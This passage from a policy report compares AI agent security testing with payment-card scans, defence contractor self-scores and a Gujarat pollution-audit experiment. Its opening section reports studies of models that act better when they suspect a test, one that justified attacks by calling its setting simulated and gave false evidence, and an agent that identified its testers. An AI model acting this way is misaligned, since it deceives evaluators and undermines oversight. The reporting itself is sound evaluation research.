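| AISI, GPT-6 Astra | Complete attacks per simulated run, filters off | 29.2% |

The 2026 contest's attack success rate is 3.2% if all attempts are counted and 12.8% if only those submitted to the judges are counted, because contestants never submitted many of their attempts. Both figures are accurate, so a vendor could publish the lower one to look good and a rival could cite the higher one.

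People don't always agree on what counts as a failure. When Reflection had three people sort 600 responses into six categories, such as answering, refusing or steering the user elsewhere, their agreement scored 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.8 after Reflection merged two categories. Reflection also warns that a score on its hacking tests depends as much on the software around the model as on the model itself. AISI has shown that giving an agent more computing power changes how capable it appears.

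Governments have made some progress on common testing methods since 2024. AISI released its testing software, Inspect, for free in April 2024 and proposed principles for evaluating safeguards in February 2025. An international network of government institutes ran a joint exercise on testing agents in July 2025 and met in Seoul a year later to keep outlining best practice. Shared software makes it much easier for one institute to repeat another's test. But vendors can ignore all this guidance, and even AIUC-1 sets no pass mark.

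A buyer can solve part of the problem by asking for the raw counts, the testers' definition of a failure, and a list of the safeguards that were on. The buyer can then recalculate a rate, but can't correct for differences between two sets of attackers.

### When a model recognises the test

Repeated testing is useful only if the agent behaves in tests as it does with customers. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and if a flaw appears only outside tests, the fourth quarterly round is hardly more likely to find it than the first.

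In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train its o3 model not to break rules covertly. The rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model misbehaved less when its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, and such reasoning was more common after training, so some of the improvement may have come from the model recognising tests.

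AISI's Astra test shows that recognizing a test can also make a model more likely to attack. Astra often discussed whether its surroundings were real, correctly pointed out some errors in the simulation, and sometimes justified going ahead with an attack on the grounds that the setting wasn't real. If nobody real could get hurt, the attack would be harmless, and the 29.2% would overstate the danger. Souly and colleagues accept that this reasoning may explain part of the increase over earlier models, but say they can't tell how much.

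They still find the behaviour worrying, with good reason. Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. It also gave false evidence that things were fake, such as claiming that a 64-character code had only 63 characters. A model that can convince itself that a real system is a simulation poses a different danger from one that behaves well only when watched.

AI agents are hard to test without their noticing. In April 2026, AISI ran an open-source agent in one of its sealed test environments, and despite the precautions the agent identified AISI by name and worked out who was operating it. Reading a model's reasoning helps testers see when it suspects a test, but AISI's tools sometimes missed Astra's remarks about simulation because Astra reasoned differently from earlier models.

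Testers of ordinary business agents have an easier job than AISI, because they don't have to simulate the whole internet. An agent could easily recognize a simulated shop as a test if it were called "Test Store 3" and all its customers were named John Smith. A tester with a normal account can avoid this problem by placing a real order for a kettle and then demanding a refund. However, a human tester can make far fewer attempts per day than an automated system, and the shop may lose some stock.

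## Payment-card security: self-assessment and quarterly outside scans

Many online shops were paying outsiders to test their systems every three months long before AI agents were on sale, because of PCI DSS, the payment-card security standard that dates from 2004. The current edition, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), applies to any organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data, or could affect its security. Its 12 principal requirements include encrypting card numbers sent over public networks and controlling physical access to card data. The Council invited comments on this edition in June 2026, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security* (2026), so a revision may follow.

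The Council writes the standard and approves assessors and scanning companies, but doesn't enforce it. Card companies such as Visa and Mastercard, and the banks that process merchants' card payments, decide who has to comply and who has to prove it.

### Questionnaires and assessors

Suppose the imaginary shop takes 100,000 Visa payments a year through its website. That puts it in the third of Visa's four merchant levels, which covers 20,000 to one million online transactions, according to the security company VikingCloud. A shop of this size assesses itself. Once a year, somebody there fills in one of the PCI Security Standards Council's questionnaires and signs an Attestation of Compliance, which declares, on the basis of the shop's own answers, that it complies. The Council's *Self-Assessment Questionnaire D for Merchants and Attestation of Compliance* (2024) contains both.

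A merchant with more than six million transactions a year needs a Report on Compliance, in which an assessor checks the merchant against the standard and records the results. Mastercard can also put a smaller merchant in this group if it thinks the risk justifies it. The assessor usually comes from an outside firm approved by the Council. But Visa also accepts a report by the merchant's own staff if a company officer signs it, so even a very large retailer can complete its yearly assessment without an outside assessor.

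Only a vendor on the Council's approved list can do the quarterly scan of internet-facing systems, which is the most mechanical of the checks and the only one that always requires an outsider. For many other requirements, a merchant may design its own controls if they achieve the same objective, but the Council doesn't allow this for the scan.

Only some merchants need these scans. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors* (2024) lists five merchant questionnaires that include them. One is for online shops that outsource the payment page to another company. The Council added scans to that questionnaire after such shops were breached "at alarming rates". These shops never handle card numbers, but an attacker who controls a shop's website could change the link to the payment page.

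### A scan from scope to proof

The shop first tells the scanning vendor which internet addresses to test. If it forgets an old server that still connects to its order system, the scan may miss that server. According to SAINT Corporation's *ASV Attestations*, written for customers of the company's scanning service, a vendor has to report possible gaps in the scope and ask the customer about them, but the customer remains responsible for the scope. In a specimen report for an "ABC Coffee Shop" (SAINT Corporation, 2019), the merchant acknowledges this responsibility and that the result covers only the scanning requirement of PCI DSS.

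The vendor's scanner then contacts each address from outside, identifies the software running there and looks for known flaws. The Council compares this to turning a doorknob to see if the door is locked. In a penetration test, a person tries to break in.

To pass, the shop must have no flaw that scores 4.0 or more on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates severity from 0 to 10. Some findings, such as an unchanged default password, fail a shop automatically, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Can entities be PCI DSS compliant if they have performed vulnerability scans*. *Reasons for PCI Compliance Status*, from the scanning company Qualys, adds software that its maker no longer supports. Qualys takes the severity scores from a database run by NIST, the US standards agency. A flaw that could only knock the website offline doesn't count, because it doesn't expose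 card data (PCI Security Standards Council, 2012).

If the merchant fails, it repairs the flaws and the vendor scans again until the merchant passes. New flaws may become public between scans, so the Council lets a merchant combine several reports to show that it has dealt with each flaw in turn. The Council doesn't allow this for a merchant that forgot to schedule a scan or left the same flaw open from one quarter to the next.

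The vendor gives the shop an attestation for the passing scan, and the shop sends its compliance documents to its bank. The bank oversees compliance and reports to Mastercard when required. Since the shop can't take cards without a bank, the bank is in a good position to insist on seeing the documents.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *For vulnerability scans, what is meant by "quarterly"* sets a limit of 90 days between scans. After the first year, the shop needs a passing scan for each of the last four quarters. It also needs a scan after any significant change to its systems, but a qualified, organisationally independent employee can run this one instead of an approved vendor. Similarly, under AIUC-1 the AI vendor runs its own tests after changes, and outsiders run tests every quarter.

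Attackers often exploit new flaws before a quarterly scan can find them. The Council cites a Qualys estimate that in 2023 attackers exploited 25% of high-risk flaws on the day of disclosure and another 50% within 19 days. If disclosures fall at random between scans 90 days apart, the chance of a scan in the first 19 days is 19/90, or about 21%. A shop that relied on the scans alone would usually learn of such a flaw after attackers had begun using it. Qualys sells scans and has an interest in the number, but even if the true pace were half as fast, the shop would need to install security updates without waiting for a scan, and the scan mainly checks whether it does.

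### How long compliance lasts

Verizon, the American telecoms company, also employs PCI assessors. Since 2008 it has tracked how many of the organisations they examine still have every required control in place at interim assessments between yearly validations.

| Year | Organisations fully compliant at the interim assessment |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 7.5% |
| 2013 | 11.1% |
| 2014 | About 20% |
| 2015 | 48.4% |
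| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2017 | 52.4% |
| 2019 | 27.9% |
| 2020 | 43.3% |

The figures for 2012 and 2013 come from eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014), and the 2017 figure from Security Magazine's *Is Payment Card Security Slipping?* (2018). The rest come from Verizon: *80 Percent of Businesses Fail Interim PCI Compliance Assessment* (2015) for 2014, Verizon (2017) for 2015 and 2016, *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* (2020) for 2019, and a note on methods for 2020. Verizon described the 2019 figure as the third straight yearly fall, so the missing 2018 figure should lie between 52.4% and 27.9%.

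Verizon's *2019 Payment Security Report Executive Insights* (2019) dates the 11.1% figure to 2012 and calls it the lowest in the series, but eWeek's date of 2013 is probably right. Violino (2015), writing for IBM, reported that nearly twice as many businesses passed their interim review in 2014 as in 2013, which fits a rise from 11.1% to 20%.

Full compliance is a hard test, so these numbers may look worse than they are. The 328 reports from 2019 and 2020 cover 146,496 controls, or roughly 450 for each organisation. If every control independently had a 99.8% chance of being in place, an organisation would have all 450 in place only about 41% of the time. In practice, lapses probably cluster in badly run companies. Still, some of the 98 organisations that failed in 2020 may have missed one log review, while others may have left card numbers unencrypted, and the percentage counts both simply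 as failures.

The sample has limits too. Violino described it as large multinational firms in more than 30 countries, all assessed by Verizon, which sells such assessments. It included only 155 firms in 2019 and 173 in 2020. The rise between those two years is too big to be chance alone, but the share of firms from the Asia-Pacific region also grew a lot, so the rise doesn't show that any firm improved. The 2019 and 2020 figures also come from Reports on Compliance, which leave out small merchants that only fill in a questionnaire, so they can't show whether self-assessment is less accurate than an assessor's report.

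Compliance with payment-card standards declines after the assessor leaves. Violino reported that only 29% of organisations were still fully compliant less than a year after validation. Verizon wrote in its 2019 report that fewer than half had programmes that kept controls from lapsing within a few months. Inside Privacy's *Verizon Report Concludes That Industry's Compliance with PCI Standards Remains Low* lists regular security testing, which should catch other lapses, among the requirements that organisations most often struggled with in Verizon's early reports.

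Verizon is also the main source linking compliance and breaches. In 2017 it reported that none of the organisations whose card breaches it had investigated was fully compliant at the time, and that these organisations did worse than others on 10 of the 12 requirements.

The second finding is better evidence than the first because it compares breached organisations with others across the requirements, although an investigator after a breach and an assessor on a routine visit may not be equally strict. The first is weaker because about half of the organisations Verizon assessed in 2015 and 2016 were not fully compliant, and most of those were presumably not breached. Investigators also know where the attacker got in and look hardest there, so with 450 controls to choose from, they will nearly always find one that wasn't working.

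In *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* (PCI Security Standards Council, 2018), the Council's chief technology officer was asked about falling compliance rates and said the Council is not involved in enforcement and can't see the survey results. A standards body that doesn't profit when companies pass has fewer conflicts of interest, but this one also had little data of its own on whether companies follow the standard.

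### The Target breach

During the 2013 Christmas season, attackers stole about 40 million payment-card records and 70 million other customer records from the American retailer Target, according to Security Magazine's *Banks Sue Target's Security Auditor Over Breach* (2014). Target had passed its PCI assessment at the end of September. It later acknowledged in government filings that it expected to be found non-compliant, because companies that suffer a breach almost always are.

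On 24 March 2014 two banks, Trustmark and Green Bank, sued both Target and Trustwave, the security firm they named as Target's assessor. Their complaint, quoted in SC Magazine's *Banks file class action against Target and Trustwave over massive breach*, alleged that Trustwave had scanned Target's systems on 20 September 2013 and reported no vulnerabilities. Target disclosed the breach 90 days later, on 19 December. If the allegation was true, the whole theft took place within the longest gap the Council now allows between quarterly scans.

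Trustwave denied responsibility, according to IBTimes UK's *Card Security Firm Trustwave Denies Responsibility in Target Data Breach* (2014), and both banks dropped the case within about a week. They did so because of an erroneous allegation against Trustwave, according to Larose's *Banks Withdraw Lawsuits Against Target and Trustwave* (2014). The suit is therefore not evidence about the quality of Trustwave's work, and it left open how much an assessor owes to banks that rely on its assessment.

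The complaint had also alleged that Trustwave monitored Target's systems around the clock, and eWeek thought the difference between monitoring and assessing mattered. An assessor who confirms that controls were in place on one date doesn't run the company's security afterwards, so holding it liable for a later breach would be dangerous. A firm paid to watch the network is in a much weaker position if it misses an intruder.

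This is reasonable, but the date of the assessment doesn't fully explain the Target case. Days after the breach, Target hired Verizon to probe its network. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) obtained the confidential report, which concluded that an attacker who got inside could reach every cash register in every Target store. The network had probably been much the same when it was assessed in September.

An outside scan wouldn't have revealed this, because it tests only the systems that face the internet. The yearly assessment might have, but a merchant can comply with PCI DSS without separating its card systems from the rest of its network. Under the current edition, a merchant that does separate them must hire or appoint someone to try to break through the separation at least once a year, and a merchant that doesn't must include more of its network in the assessment. So Target's assessor may have missed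 a failure, or there may have been no failure to record under the rules of the time. The claims against Trustwave were withdrawn, so no court had to decide which.

Hunton's *Target Data Breach Litigation* (2015) reports that in September 2015 a federal judge let the institutions that had issued the stolen cards sue Target as a group over the cost of replacing cards and reimbursing fraud. Target's certificate had not stopped the banks from suing.

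### What carries over to AI agents

This division of labour carries over well to AI. The Council sets the rules, competing companies run the scans, and a bank that bears part of the risk receives the proof. AIUC, by contrast, both sets the rules and runs the tests. A merchant chooses and pays its scanning vendor, as an AI vendor chooses its auditor, but a published pass mark leaves the scanner less room to be lenient. The bank's role is harder to copy, because a shop that buys an AI refund agent has little power over the vendor. The nearest equivalent would be an insurer or a very large customer that refused to go ahead without proof.

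The parts of AIUC-1 that auditors review only once a year include access reviews, approvals and logs, the same sort of controls that lapsed in Verizon's sample. A buyer shouldn't assume that a review an auditor saw in February still takes place in August, and quarterly attacks on the agent won't necessarily reveal that it has stopped.

The pass mark is much harder to transfer to AI red-teaming. A scanner checks for a list of known flaws, such as an outdated web server, which it recognises by its version. A repeat scan will find the same flaw, and a rival's scanner should too, until the shop installs the new version. No complete list exists of the sentences that might persuade an AI agent to give a refund, and whether one of them works can depend on its exact wording and on the conversation before it.

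Severity scores don't transfer to AI agents either. A flaw in a web server has a base score that applies wherever the software runs, but the harm from fooling an agent depends on what its owner lets it do.

A list of attacks that have already worked, such as those from public red-teaming contests, could still provide a minimum test. An agent that is vulnerable to attacks published last year shouldn't be certified, just as a shop with a default password shouldn't pass a scan. But passing would show only that the agent had withstood a basic check. The software around the agent, such as its servers and libraries, can have ordinary flaws, and ordinary scans work as well for these as they do for any other website.

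Attacks on an agent are more like penetration tests than scans, and the Council treats penetration tests quite differently. PCI DSS requires them only once a year and after significant changes, and a qualified employee may do them. The Council sets no pass mark because it doesn't think a penetration test can be passed or failed. It warns that a test that finds nothing "is typically indicative of shortcomings of the penetration tester". This is a sensible starting assumption for tests of AI agents, since contestants in the 2025 contest broke every model they attacked, but it may be unfair to testers of a small, well-built system.

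By this comparison, AIUC-1's quarterly outside attacks are more demanding than anything the card industry asks of its human testers. But PCI DSS is stricter about what customers get to see. Since 31 March 2025, a cloud company that hosts many merchants has had to either let them run their own penetration tests or give them evidence of tests on the infrastructure they use. It may black out details, as long as customers can still tell whether the testing met the requirements. AI vendors could do the same for buyers, and a buyer could ask for it in the contract.

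## US defence contractors: self-reported scores and outside assessments

Verizon's payment-card figures leave out merchants that only fill in a questionnaire, so they can't show how accurate self-assessment is. The US Department of Defense (DoD) has better evidence. Since late 2020 its contractors have had to score their own security against a fixed list of requirements, and outsiders have scored some of those companies against the same list.

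### The rule and the score

About 200,000 private companies supply the department, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Many hold controlled unclassified information, such as engineering drawings, which the government wants them to protect even though it isn't classified. Contractors that hold it must meet the 110 requirements in NIST's SP 800-171, and had until 31 December 2017 to do so.

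Since 30 November 2020 contractors have also had to post a score in a DoD database, the Supplier Performance Risk System. A company that meets every requirement scores 110. It loses one, three or five points for each missing requirement, depending on how much damage the gap could do, and the minimum score is −203. A score of 104 could mean six minor gaps, or one serious gap and one minor one. The score is more informative than Verizon's compliance rate, which doesn't distinguish a company with one lapse from a company with a hundred.

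The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) assigns a contractor's self-assessment a confidence level of "Low" because the contractor generated the score itself. Government staff carry out more reliable assessments, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires contractors to give them access to facilities, systems and personnel. The department expected to assess contractors about once every three years, unless a programme's risk or a change in security called for a different interval.

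### What auditors found in 2019

Before the scores existed, contractors simply agreed to the requirements when they signed a contract. In 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked the department's inspector general to check whether they were complying. The inspector general published the *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* in 2019.

The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth $1 million or more. They dropped 17, because the contract had expired or the company held no controlled information on its own network, and added one from an earlier audit. They examined the security controls of nine of these ten and found deficiencies at all nine.

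| What contractors failed to do | Number |
|---|---|
| Lock accounts soon enough after inactivity or failed logins | 8 |
| Require multifactor authentication | 7 |
| Require strong passwords | 7 |
| Fix known vulnerabilities in time | 6 |
| Protect controlled information on removable media | 6 |

Multifactor authentication means logging in with something besides a password, such as a token. The count of seven is probably too low, because according to the detailed findings, two of the nine contractors didn't use it at all and the other seven didn't use it on every workstation.

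Some of the contractors' explanations show how a self-assessment can be wrong without anybody lying. One company thought it didn't need multifactor authentication because its building had strong physical security. A system administrator at another believed it wasn't standard for small businesses and would cause them financial hardship. People who think this way may well mark the requirement as met or irrelevant. A third contractor turned on multifactor authentication during the audit.

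The department's contracting offices had no process to verify a contractor's security before awarding a contract, and they didn't always know which contracts involved controlled information. Another inspector general report found that contractors doing military research also failed to protect such information, according to Inside Defense.

### MORSECORP

MORSECORP, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, worked for the Army and the Air Force. In the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2025), it accepted responsibility for facts that include its scores.

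| Date | Score | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 104 | MORSECORP |
| July 2022 | −142 | An outside consultant |
| June 2023 | 57 | A third party |
| October 2023 | 82 | A third party |
| May 2024 | 110 | A third party |

The first two scores are 246 points apart on a 313-point scale. The consultant told MORSECORP that it had implemented about 22% of the 110 requirements, or roughly 24.

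Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation. The scores were 18 months apart, and a consultant who hopes to sell the repairs has a reason to be strict. The consultant also proposed 72 plans for closing the gaps, of which 28 covered only documentation, 13 were purely technical and 31 were both. A company may follow a sensible practice without documenting it, and its own staff will count that practice where an outsider won't. So the −142 doesn't mean that 78% of the company's protections were absent.

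But these explanations don't justify MORSECORP's score of 104. The next outside score, after the company had almost a year to make repairs, was still 47 points lower. Until the day it reported the 104, MORSECORP also had no consolidated written plans describing what each of its systems included and how that system met the requirements. The department's method defines a self-assessment as a review of those plans, so MORSECORP had either just finished them or scored itself without them.

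MORSECORP knew about its score of −142 for 323 days before it changed its entry in the database. During that time, a contracting officer who looked up the company would have seen a nearly perfect score. In the same period, its head of security, Kevin Berich, sued on the government's behalf, and the government subpoenaed the company about its security practices. MORSECORP posted a score of 57 three months after the subpoena and never posted the −142.

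MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million, half of it restitution. Berich's share was $851,000, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The agreement doesn't release individuals from liability, and Berich's complaint also named the chief executive, according to Foley's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*.

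### Liability for a false score

The government relied on the False Claims Act, under which a company that knowingly submits a false claim for government money can owe up to three times the loss, plus penalties. It argued that MORSECORP's claims for payment were false because the company knew it hadn't met the security terms of its contracts. The company's knowledge matters under this Act, whereas the FTC doesn't have to prove intent when it pursues deceptive marketing.

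This could discourage a contractor from hiring an outside assessor, since the assessor's report is good proof of what the contractor knew. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) calls the case the first settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its self-reported score after an outside assessor gave it a lower one. Avoiding an outside assessment isn't safe either, because the Act also covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The better course for a contractor that receives a low score is to post it promptly.

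An AI vendor that sells to a federal agency and knowingly misreports its security runs the same risk. If the vendor of the refund agent misleads a private shop, the shop can't use this law, and the vendor's head of security can't sue under it and keep a share of any money recovered. This hurts private buyers, because most of them can't tell that a score is false, while insiders can.

### How typical the gap is

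MORSECORP overstated its score by 246 points, but its case doesn't show how much contractors typically overstate theirs. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts the case as the ninth settlement since the Justice Department announced its cybersecurity fraud initiative in 2021, and the third about SP 800-171. Such cases tend to need an insider's complaint and strong evidence, and they leave out both contractors who scored themselves accurately and those who exaggerated and got away with it.

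The inspector general's group is less skewed, but it includes only nine contractors, and the auditors didn't choose them at random. If they had, finding deficiencies at all nine would imply with 95% confidence that at least 72% of such contractors had some deficiency (0.72^9 ≈ 0.05), though possibly a minor one.

Commercial sources also report large gaps, though most have something to sell. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Reality Check* describes assessments of contractors who knew about the rule and wanted to comply. None met every requirement, and on average they had implemented 39% of them. In a 2026 survey reported by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, 63% of contractors that had undergone a third-party assessment said they passed on the first attempt. But 97% of them had hired outside help to prepare, and the pass rate is self-reported.

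Contractors have become less sure of their own scores. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) covers a survey of 302 contractors published by CyberSheath, a compliance company. The average self-score was 51, up from 33 a year earlier, but the share of contractors who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell to 65%, from 89% in 2025 and 94% in 2024.

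An average of 51 means that many contractors admit to large gaps, so self-reports have some value. More than eight years after the deadline, the average self-reported score is 59 points short of full marks. Confidence may have fallen because scores have become less accurate, or because the prospect of outside assessments made contractors look harder at what they had reported.

### The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification

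The department responded to the 2019 audit by creating the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020, and simplified it in 2024. For most contractors, CMMC changes how compliance is checked but not the security requirements.

| Level | Information the contractor holds | Requirements | Who assesses | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor | Yearly |
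| 2, self-assessed | Controlled information that isn't defence-related | 110 | The contractor | Every three years |
| 2, certified | Defence-related controlled information | 110 | An accredited outside firm | Every three years |
| 3 | Critical controlled information | 134 | The government's own assessment centre | Every three years |

At every level, a senior company official must also affirm each year that the company still meets the requirements. Between assessments, a certified contractor relies on this self-attestation, though a false affirmation can bring liability under the False Claims Act. Three years is a long gap between assessments, given that Verizon found many companies' payment-card controls lapsed within months of one. ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, by comparison, return every year.

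Roles are more clearly divided than under AIUC-1. NIST writes the requirements, private firms assess contractors and issue the Level 2 certificates, and a separate body, The Cyber AB, authorises those firms. DCMA, the defence agency that runs the government's assessment centre, also checks each firm's systems before the firm can assess others. However, *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting* reports that an inspector general's audit found gaps in the authorisation process.

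### Cost and the shortage of assessors

Small businesses make up about three-quarters of the department's suppliers. The department estimated in 2021 that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, told a congressional hearing in November 2026 that he had received a quote of just under $200,000, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. One risk GAO identified is that small firms will leave the defence market, according to Butzel's *More CMMC Concerns Highlighted in the New GAO Report*.

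Lattie's quote covered preparation and repairs as well as the assessor's fee. Contractors that already hold controlled information have been required to do most of that work since 2017, so for them only the fee is a cost of verification. Self-assessment looks cheap partly because it lets a company put off the work. In CyberSheath's survey, 53% of contractors called their compliance budgets "just right" and 24% said they had more than enough. This suggests that cost isn't the main obstacle for everyone, though a five-person company may still be unable to pay.

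There are too few assessors. About 80,000 contractors would need Level 2 certification, according to ExecutiveGov, and in December 2025 there were 92 authorised firms with 290 lead assessors. A three-year cycle means nearly 27,000 assessments a year, or about 290 per firm. If every assessment needs one lead assessor, each lead assessor would have to finish about 92 a year, or nearly two a week. Experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) said the programme needed thousands of assessors.

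The department could also reduce the number of companies that need a certificate. Witnesses at the November hearing complained that the department marks documents inconsistently, so a company may have to secure a whole package of data when only a small part is sensitive. The inspector general criticised the same problem in 2019.

### The suspended second phase

The first phase, which relies mainly on self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025. The second, which would have added assessments by outside firms, was due a year later but didn't begin. On 13 July 2026 the department suspended it for a 60-day review but kept self-assessments (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). Contracting officers were told in a September memo to remove requirements for third-party assessment, and the suspension was still in force at the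 time of the November hearing.

The department received more than 1,100 responses from industry, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said the programme should depend less on assessments at a single point in time. That criticism of a three-year certificate is fair, but the pause leaves the department with self-scores and whatever evaluations its own staff can carry out. In October the department's task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

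Some large contractors may keep requiring outside assessments anyway. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* covers a survey by Redspin, an assessment company, in which only 23.3% of prime contractors said they were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors. Another 39.5% hadn't decided.

The department could learn how far to trust self-scores without requiring 80,000 certificates. Contractors must already give its staff access. If government assessors visited 400 contractors chosen at random, the department could estimate the share that overstate their scores to within about five percentage points. It could also publish the average gap between self-reported and assessed scores without naming any contractor. A dishonest contractor would have little to fear from a 1 in 200 chance of a visit, so the visits would be more useful for measuring overstatement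 than for deterring it.

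## Pollution audits in Gujarat: who chooses and pays the auditor

In an experiment that began in 2009 in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, researchers used unannounced visits to check outside auditors, whom the audited companies had chosen and paid. Similar visits could show how far defence contractors overstate their scores.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) worked with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state's environmental regulator, to change who chose and paid the auditors of some industrial plants. Before the change, the plants hired their own auditors, just as AI vendors pick their auditors and merchants pick their scanning vendors. The researchers knew of no market in which the audited company didn't hire its auditor directly.

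### The audit system before the experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired a certified audit firm, which sent a team for about a day in each of three seasons to measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases. The firm then sent its report to the plant and the regulator.

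The audit rules looked strict. Each team needed four members with relevant degrees, had to renew its certification every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for a false report. A plant that submitted no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

Neither the regulator nor the plants trusted the audit reports. The regulator reviewed them mostly as a formality, and plant owners went to court, unsuccessfully, to abolish the audits because the regulator didn't act on them. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. An AI buyer can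 check for the same problem by asking how many days the testers worked and what the vendor paid them.

### Four changes

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool raised for the study. This fee covered the average cost of the work and left a small margin. Staff from engineering colleges that never audited these plants made unannounced visits, typically ten days after the auditor, and repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places.

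The fourth change, in the second year, tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 of the 473 plants.

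### Readings just under the limit

The clearest example is the dust and soot from the plants' boilers, which the law limited to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the colleges found that 59% did.

The auditors' readings were also suspiciously alike, with 73% of them between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. If plants were cleaning up just enough to satisfy the law, the colleges would have found the same cluster. An auditor who is making up a number has good reason to choose one that passes without attracting attention.

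In the table, the excess is the auditors' share of readings in a range minus the colleges' share.

| Readings late in the second year | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust and soot: auditors' readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust and soot: colleges' readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: auditors' excess just under the limit | 27 points | 8.5 points |
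| All pollutants: auditors' excess anywhere under the limit | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports that a plant was within the limit, though the dust and soot figures show that some remained.

### Whether the plants polluted less

Six months after the last audit, plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. For the organic waste in their effluent, that would be a reduction of about 43 milligrams per litre, where the average discharge was 191 and the legal limit was 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

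This result is weaker than the one about the auditors. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.40 standard deviations, and a few very dirty plants in the control group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Plants slightly over the limit had little reason to fear an honest auditor. The regulator's records show that when its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases, but it did so in under 10% of cases when the plant was less than 50% over.

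The researchers tentatively estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at about $7,300. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions and that their cost estimate covers only part of what plants spent on cleaning up.

### What the design can and can't show

The researchers chose the plants for the new system by lottery, so the two groups should have differed only by chance. The groups were similar on most of the characteristics the researchers checked, such as size, fuel and past citations. If the researchers had asked for volunteers, the cleaner plants might have come forward, and honest reports about clean plants would not have shown whether the system worked.

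Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new system. Their character and training were the same under both systems, so the terms of the work must explain most of the difference, rather than the new system attracting more honest auditors.

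About 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison of reports. Adjusting for the kinds of plant that failed to submit made little difference to the main findings. The pollution survey avoided this problem by including the plants that hadn't submitted.

The lottery can't show which of the four changes mattered, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Testing every combination would have needed 16 groups of about 30 plants each, far too few per group to measure the effects. The researchers also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If no one repeats the measurements, an auditor can keep the extra money from a higher fee without doing better work, and randomly assigning auditors does little if the fee doesn't cover the work.

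Pay for accuracy began a year after the other changes, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations under the new system at the start of the second year, but did not under the old system. However, auditors also learned at that point how their first-year readings had scored, which may itself have made them more careful.

The Gujarat regulator was changing its rules to make audits independent, according to 3ie, an organisation that helped fund the study. India's national Environment Audit Rules came into force on 29 August 2025 and provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. This provision is the closest successor to the experiment's approach, though the experiment doesn't show that random assignment works without the other three changes. Law and Other Things' *The Environment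 Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and poor transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

### Factory audits

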